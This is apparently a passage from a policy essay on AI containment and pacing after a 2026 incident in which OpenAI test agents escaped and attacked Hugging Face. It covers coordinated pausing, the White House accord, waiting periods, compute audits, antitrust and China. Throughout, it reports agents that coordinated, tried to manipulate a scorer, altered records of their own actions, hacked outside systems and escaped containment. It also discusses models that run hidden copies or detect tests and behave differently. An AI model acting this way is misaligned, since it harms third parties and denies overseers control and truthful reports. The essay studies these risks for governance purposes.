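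The incident's influence on the September calls for pacing is clearer. Amodei cites the Hugging Face incident as one of two reasons he changed his mind about the pace of development. The other is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He writes that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. According to Platformer, METR's report also revived the debate about whether lawmakers should hurry to build ways of pacing development. The lawmakers behind the three state laws published their own call for coordinated pacing little more than a week after that report, although the timing does not prove a connection.

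The incident seems to have made people more willing to act on a concern they already had. Most of the resulting commitments are about pacing, testing and outside access, but Anthropic's tighter sandboxes and real-time monitoring are the best evidence that one developer's failure can improve containment at another.

### Would stopping the attack have wasted the warning?

Well before the incident, Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher in Prague, had argued with Greenblatt about whether containment deprives the world of useful warnings. Kulveit thinks that if a company stops its system before it does harm, the public will hear at most a vague report, and the company may do little. He doubts that any developer would shut down because it had caught a model sabotaging its work. He points out that governments regulated aviation safety only after people had died, even where engineers already knew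 about the problem.

He also worries that control measures mostly prevent small and medium accidents. He expects accidents to range fairly smoothly from trivial to catastrophic, and thinks the ones that control measures miss would come from more capable systems that had learned to hide what they were doing. If problems are going to reach the outside world, he would rather less capable systems caused them.

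Greenblatt accepts that this could happen but doubts that it makes control harmful overall. He would be surprised if avoiding looking for misbehaviour were the best way to gather evidence of it. He asks which incidents would be frightening enough to provoke a strong response but carry little enough existential risk for the warning to be worth it. The clearest example he can think of is a fairly weak AI that escapes and causes obvious damage while trying to gain power, which he considers unlikely.

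He thinks a misaligned system is more likely to sabotage research or secretly run unmonitored copies of itself inside the company. Nobody outside would notice either, so only the company could catch the system. He expects that catching a system as it tried to launch such copies would persuade people about as well as discovering that it had succeeded. He makes an exception for escapes, which could provoke a much stronger response if caught only after they had gone further, though he thinks an escape might well go unnoticed. He does not expect accidents that kill members of the public until it is too late for a warning to help.

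In the 2026 incident, a system escaped, did visible damage without endangering humanity, and drew a strong response. The agents were trying to pass a test rather than gain lasting power, so this was not quite the case Greenblatt thought unlikely. But it supports Kulveit on one point, by showing that medium-sized accidents can happen and can be useful. Astral Codex Ten draws a similar lesson, that most people accept an obvious danger only once it has happened, though it adds that a real superintelligence would try to avoid giving such warnings.

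Problems that stayed inside the companies attracted much less attention. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in late May, but outsiders heard about them only after the break-in. Anthropic reversed its three days of training in February and disclosed this at the end of August, in a post about later incidents. In both cases, competitors had no reason to act for months because the evidence was not public.

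Competitors could have learned most of what they did even if the escape had failed. If OpenAI had stopped the agents on the first day, it could still have published evidence that 1,200 of them had coordinated, tried to manipulate the scorer and tried to alter records of their own actions. Hugging Face's disclosure did not identify the culprit, and only OpenAI's records showed that a developer's test had gone wrong. The damage mainly made it harder for OpenAI to stay silent, because an outside company had already gone public and called the police.

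The earlier example gives a rough idea of how much more persuasive an escape would have to be than a caught attempt. Suppose a caught attempt has a one-in-three chance of persuading all three rivals to contain their systems. The average chance of catastrophe is then 62%. Now suppose instead that the leader leaves its system uncontained and the system escapes harmlessly at month 3. The chance of catastrophe is 40% if the escape persuades all four companies to contain their systems from then on, and 86% if it does not. The escape would have to persuade them 52% of the time to match the caught attempt's average of 62%.

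The difference between 33% and 52% is not enormous, so Kulveit's argument deserves serious consideration. But the calculation assumes a harmless escape, and no developer can choose how much damage its uncontained system will do. Publishing detailed evidence of escape attempts that were caught could close much of the gap without that risk. The dispute is therefore a better reason to disclose such evidence than to give up containment.

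### How evidence reaches other companies

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August. Each company could then see its rival's faults directly instead of relying on the rival's reports, and its tests might find problems that the rival's own tests had missed. However, the exercise covered only models that customers could already use. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal, so a similar exchange in 2026 would not have included it.

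The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information privately with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company may tell its competitors more than it would tell the public. But the leading Chinese developers are not members, and outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has shared its most embarrassing incidents.

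California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An escape like OpenAI's could fall outside both definitions. The state is to publish anonymised summaries once a year, which is too slow and too vague to help a competitor that is a few months behind.

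METR wants companies to log every case in which an agent clearly violates the intentions of its developers and users, and to have the most serious cases investigated in depth. The investigators would try to establish what motivated the behaviour, The Decoder reports. This would help distinguish a misaligned model from a badly built test, which is where Anthropic first went wrong.

Companies also publish risk reports, which cover a system's overall danger as well as particular incidents. Anthropic's August report describes, among other things, how the company monitors its internal coding agents.

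A company may leave its most sensitive examples out of the published version of a report. A competitor that reads only that version could be too confident in the company's methods, and might copy monitoring that works less well than it appears to. Evaluators embedded in the company could correct this impression sooner if they were free to publish their conclusions.

### Why faults are harder to share than capabilities

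Disclosing that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios writes that this prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for new models. The government acted even though no accident had occurred, and the disclosure also showed customers and investors how good Anthropic's technology was. A company that reports a misaligned model gets no such benefit, and it invites lawsuits, regulation and questions from Congress.

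News of a new capability may encourage rivals to catch up by showing them what is possible, and knowing the methods behind it can help them narrow the leading developer's lead, whereas news of a fault mostly helps them avoid harm. Since one uncontained system may endanger everyone, the leader benefits if its rivals fix the same fault. It therefore has a reason to share what it learns about the fault, even with companies it would never help to build a better model.

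The two kinds of finding cannot always be separated. A full account of an escape reveals what the system can do, and perhaps how someone else could do it. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing the behaviour, the conditions that led to it and a simulated test for it, and giving the technical details only to the companies whose software needs repair. Anthropic's simulations suggest that such tests can be useful to a competitor.

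Faults are also harder to confirm than capabilities. Anyone with access to a model can check that it solves a difficult problem, but a fault may appear only in rare circumstances or when the model does not classify the situation as a test. A rival that fails to reproduce a fault in its own model may conclude that the model is safe. It would learn more by searching its past records, as Anthropic did, but a company that expects punishment for whatever it finds has a reason not to search. Neither of the organisations Anthropic contacted in July had known anything was wrong.

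## Whether competitors can keep to a common restraint

A warning from one developer does not oblige the others to do anything. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett of GovAI, proposed a scheme in which the discovery of a dangerous model at one company would oblige all of them to stop related work. Companies have since accepted some of what such a scheme would need, mainly testing and outside inspection, but they have not agreed to stop or slow down together.

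### A pause that spreads

The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or manipulating people.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
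4. The developer contains the failed model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Containment is part of step 4, and the matching pauses in step 3 give it time to be useful. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and needs a four-month pause. If it pauses alone, its rival has an equally dangerous system after three months and is a month ahead when the pause ends. If the rival pauses for the same four months, it doesn't have that system until seven months have passed, and the leader is still three months ahead when work resumes.

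Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing, and how similar another company's model must be before that company has to stop. The second question would be harder to answer if misalignment triggered the pause. Competitors tend to reach the same capabilities within months, so if one company's model can break into computers, its rivals should expect the same of their next models. But the experiments on cheating found enormous differences between models, so a company told that a rival's model cheats could reasonably reply that its own does not.

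The four versions of the scheme differ mainly in who enforces the pause.

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Companies can ignore it |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, through a contract with penalties | A company can pay the penalty and carry on |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every participant's models | Companies may refuse to give one body so much power |
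| Legal requirement | A regulator that can investigate and fine | Laws take time, and companies may lobby to weaken them |

Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least, since a single company that doesn't take part could do severe harm. They think a mutual auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable. Each company would sign a contract with the auditor, not with its competitors. The auditor would tell everyone when a model failed and decide when work could resume. Eventually they want the law to require pausing.

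Alaga and Schuett raise many objections to their own scheme. A leader might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold its competitors back, or a follower might do so to catch up. Open testing and protection for whistleblowers would make such dishonesty riskier. Companies might also keep improving their methods during a pause and then leap ahead when it ended, so the pause has to restrict research as well as releases. This is difficult because some safety research also makes models more capable. They suggest limiting the data and computing power available for safety work during a pause, and capping how much capability it may add.

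Another objection is that companies could cheat on the tests, either by training their models to pass them or by deploying a different version from the one the auditor saw. Keeping the test questions secret would help prevent the first, and comparing digital fingerprints of the two versions' weights would help detect the second. A worse problem has emerged since 2023, as models increasingly detect when they are being tested and could pass by behaving differently. A pause that begins only when a model fails may then never begin, even if every company is honest.

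### What the companies have accepted

In September 2026, Amodei proposed a three-step plan, partly in response to the Hugging Face incident. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators to check its safety practices, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Third, the US and other democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. He does not insist on this order.

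Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. By mid-October it had given six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools in its offices, though it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI has matched the step only in part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" on the day Amodei's essay appeared. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with limited access.

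In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

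In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and the choice of partners but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presents it as fulfilling a different, weaker commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

President Trump and six companies signed that accord on September 29. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

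- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

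The last layer addresses a real weakness, because executives can dismiss internal safety warnings. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had done so months before its models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, such warnings should reach directors who do not run the company.

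But the accord sets no penalties and no limits on speed. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and acknowledged that some of the measures might one day become law. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as evidence that the companies were accepting responsibility.

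### Containing rivals or slowing them

A common rule can preserve more of the delay gained by the leader's containment if it makes rivals contain their systems or slows their development. In the earlier example, a rival caught up after three months and lost control of its system two weeks later, so the leader's 12 months of containment gained only three and a half months. If a rule made the rival's restrictions hold for six months, the leader's containment would gain nine months. If a rule instead doubled the time the rival needed to catch up, the leader's containment would gain six and a half months.

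The accord's line about hacking is a containment requirement, and the outside auditor and the board committee make it harder to neglect. But the accord does not specify how strong the controls should be, so a company could set up all four layers and still have a sandbox that fails within weeks. The accord also does not limit the speed of development, so it does not lengthen the time a rival needs to catch up.

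Embedded evaluators can only check whether a company is containing its systems or slowing down. Amodei's second step could cover both, because companies might write containment into their safety standards and slow down under the limits on progress.

The law that Amodei outlined in November would go further than the accord by letting the government block a dangerous model's internal use as well as its release. The power over internal use matters most for containment because a misaligned model can do harm inside a company before any customer sees it. Lifland expects bitter arguments over individual decisions, because nobody can yet assess these risks precisely, but he supports it as better than trusting companies to judge their own risks. Mowshowitz adds that Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through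 carelessness.

### Waiting periods

Amodei's proposed law would also make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. This is mainly a form of pacing, but it is also partly containment, because it keeps a new model away from its successors while evaluators examine it. The model could still do other work, so it would still need a sandbox.

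Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. It has also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). In his reply to Amodei, Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these measures would achieve.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait for every model | about 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
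| 14-day wait for every model | about 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. The estimate for the longest wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to look further ahead. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, whereas Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

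A company that finished a new model every month for a year would have to observe twelve 60-day waits, or about two years in total. It would lose only a few months because the waits overlap and, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

A simple calculation shows how little this delays them. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to the capability of the model that assists it, and both double every 12 months. If researchers always have to use the model they had two months ago, doubling takes 13.3 months. If doubling would otherwise take three months, it takes 4.2. In both cases each doubling takes a little over a month longer, however many models the company trains along the way. The total delay therefore depends on how many doublings remain, which would explain why it is longer for the later milestones.

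Delaying pretraining gains even less because it holds up only one run, once. Researchers keep improving their methods during those six weeks and can use the idle computers for experiments. The postponed run then presumably produces a better model than it would have in November, so the company recovers most of the lost time.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. The comparison is fair as a judgement of how much time the wait gains. Lifland views the wait more favourably, partly because a company that has tried a short wait knows how to carry out a longer one.

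A company that adopted the longer wait alone would reach full automation about two months late and could lose its place among the leading American developers as a result. It therefore has good reason to want a common rule.

Larsen and Dean's proposed 15% cap on computing power for capability research would gain more time, about a year by their estimate. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later. In the calculation above, the two-month wait lengthens a 12-month doubling by 11% but a three-month doubling by 39%.

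### Secret defection

Voluntary pledges tend to fail in models of the AI race because each company would gain by breaking a common rule while the others kept it. Whether a rule can hold therefore depends largely on whether anyone would notice a breach.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on AI research requires someone to check how companies use their computing power. Even a waiting period, which doesn't directly limit computing power, requires this check, because a company could secretly use its new model on unmonitored chips. Shutting the chips off altogether would be easier to check, but few companies or governments would accept it.

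Larsen and Dean describe how the checking might work. Each company logs every job on its chips, including who started it, which model it used and how long it ran. The company then sorts the jobs into those that could make AI more capable and those that could not. Every two weeks or so, it publishes the totals and describes perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from the second group. An outside auditor verifies the report. In their example, a company that is not pacing itself uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 4% for other research.

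Random checks of this kind can be effective. Suppose a company disguises some capability research as safety work, and the disguised projects use 5% of the computing power from which the auditor draws its sample. If each project's chance of selection is proportional to the computing power it uses, a sample of 30 includes at least one disguised project 79% of the time. Over four reports, or about two months, the chance is over 99%. The auditor still has to recognize that the project's description is misleading, and sampling cannot catch jobs that the company never logged.

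Larsen and Dean concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company under a 15% cap could secretly use 21%. By the rough square-root rule from the discussion of leads, its research would then go about 18% faster than an honest competitor's, gaining about two months a year. That is a serious advantage when leads are so short, but much less than the company would gain by ignoring the cap.

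The same error would be far more damaging to a rule on containment. Slowing 94% of a company's research achieves most of what a slowdown requires, but if a company contains only 94% of its systems, one of the other 6% may escape. To find out whether containment works, auditors need to look beyond the totals by attacking the sandboxes, reading the alerts and checking what staff did about them.

Evaluators also need to talk to employees. Most containment failures so far have come from carelessness rather than cheating, and logs are unlikely to show a risk that nobody thought to record. An engineer might mention to an evaluator over lunch that the company's monitors were not running on some tests, as happened at OpenAI. The limits on conversation in OpenAI's pilot therefore hinder checks on containment more than checks on a cap on computing power.

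Outside evaluators can be useful even with limited rights. Apollo Research is allowed to tell the public about the conditions and limitations of its work at OpenAI, so competitors can judge how far to trust a report that finds no problems. NPR writes that a recent report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development caused concern across the field. Competitors need this kind of information to decide whether to trust each other's restraint.

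### Antitrust law

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve their products more slowly closely resembles one. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and they claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

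The plaintiffs rely mainly on public statements. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each agreed publicly with Amodei's September essay on the day he published it. The plaintiffs also cite the July petition as an earlier stage of the coordination. A court would have to decide whether statements like these amount to an agreement.

The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing among themselves to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes, to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. If the plaintiffs won, the companies could still restrain themselves individually or under a law, but a private agreement would become very risky.

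Amodei wrote that the government should mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. A waiver could help because fear of lawsuits might deter companies from discussing even measures that would clearly protect the public. Alaga and Schuett point out that governments have granted exemptions in other industries on matters of public importance. They warn that without an exemption, US courts may not accept social benefit as a defence for an agreement that harms competition.

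One objection is that companies could use safety as a cover for protecting their profits. The largest developers might agree on standards that newcomers could not afford, or postpone expensive improvements that customers wanted. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead attorney, argues more broadly that AI could escape human control if private agreements between powerful companies determine how safe it is. His argument is a strong one for public oversight of any waiver, but it is less convincing as a case for unrestricted competition, which also leaves safety to the companies.

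Alaga and Schuett suggest ways to reduce the legal risk without an exemption. Companies can each commit to pause independently, without discussing it, or let a shared auditor tell the others about a failed test. Companies should avoid agreeing on prices or output, sharing commercial secrets, or punishing those that don't take part. Neither Alaga nor Schuett is an antitrust expert, and they advise companies to ask the regulators first.

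An agreement on containment probably carries less legal risk than an agreement on pacing. Requiring every company to test its sandboxes and report escapes resembles an ordinary safety standard, and customers lose little by it. A shared limit on how fast models improve directly restricts what customers can buy. Altman has said that safety work need not wait for a waiver, which is plausible for containment but less so for a joint slowdown. A law requiring a waiting period would be safer than an agreement to wait, because each company would be obeying the law rather than coordinating with its competitors.

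### China

A rule that bound only American companies would leave out Moonshot and DeepSeek. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that the danger of China catching up during a pause was overblown, for three reasons. They expected pauses to be too short for China to catch up meaningfully, US export controls to keep the best chips from Chinese companies, and fear of the Communist Party to discourage those companies from building frontier language models. The third expectation has clearly proved wrong, and some chips have got past the export controls. The first still holds for short pauses. If China did not slow down at all, the two-month delay from Amodei's longer waiting period would use up a quarter to a third of an American lead of six to eight months.

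The loss would probably be smaller because, as the AI Futures Project and Parrack argue, Chinese companies would have less to copy and the US has far more computing power. Amodei proposes combining moderate precautions with tighter controls on chips, and he supports three bills for this purpose. The two policies may conflict, since a Chinese government that sees the US trying to hold it back has less reason to trust an American offer of shared restraint.

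Diplomacy has made little progress. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on July 6, 2026, where the UN Secretary-General called for a global system of governance. But Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) says the United States and China moved further apart during that summer's meetings. In September, around the time of a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded this in November.

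The hotline does not commit either country to contain or slow anything, but its most immediate use might be to prevent a misunderstanding. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the victim knew only that an AI agent was responsible. If a similar attack hit a Chinese power company, Beijing might well suspect the US government, which could prevent retaliation by quickly admitting that a company had lost control of its system. It could do so only if the company had noticed and told it. The hotline could also carry warnings about misalignment, which would give Chinese developers a reason to check their own systems.

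An agreement on containment may be easier to reach with China than an agreement to slow down. Each country has its own reasons to keep its systems from escaping, since they might damage its own networks first. Containing systems also means giving up less of a lead than slowing down would, so there is less to gain by cheating. To verify containment, however, inspectors would have to see how a foreign developer runs its most secret systems, whereas they could verify a complete halt partly by confirming that chips are switched off.

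Such an agreement would also have to cover open-weight models, which nobody can contain after release. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, participants would not publish the weights of frontier models at all. Chinese companies have built much of their reputation abroad on open models, so this might be the hardest term for them to accept. A narrower rule could apply only to models that fail a test for dangerous capabilities.

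### What would show that a restraint is holding

Companies can easily keep a promise that doesn't disadvantage them, so an observer should look for cases where keeping it did. It would be good evidence if Anthropic finished a much better model when a competitor was about to overtake it, and evaluators confirmed that the new model stayed out of capability research for the full 14 days. Stronger evidence would be several competitors holding back models at the same time because one of them had failed a test, which would be the first real instance of coordinated pausing.

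A cap on research should show up in the published figures. In Larsen and Dean's illustration of pacing, the share of computing power going to capability research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. If a company reported such a fall but its models kept improving as fast as before, auditors would have reason to look for research hidden elsewhere, although better methods could also explain the improvement. Auditors would also need to test internal models, because a company can keep its best models to itself.

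Containment is harder to judge from outside, because a period without reported escapes may mean only that companies have stopped reporting them. Suppose escapes would otherwise become public about once a month. Three months without a report would then happen by chance only 5% of the time, but the cause could be concealment rather than better containment. Reports of many attempts that companies caught early, and very few that victims discovered first, would be more reassuring than no reports.

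Evaluators could also stage harmless escapes without warning the security staff, and time the response. Such a drill would test OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attack in time. Running the same drill at every company that signed the accord would show how many of them could catch such an attack in time.
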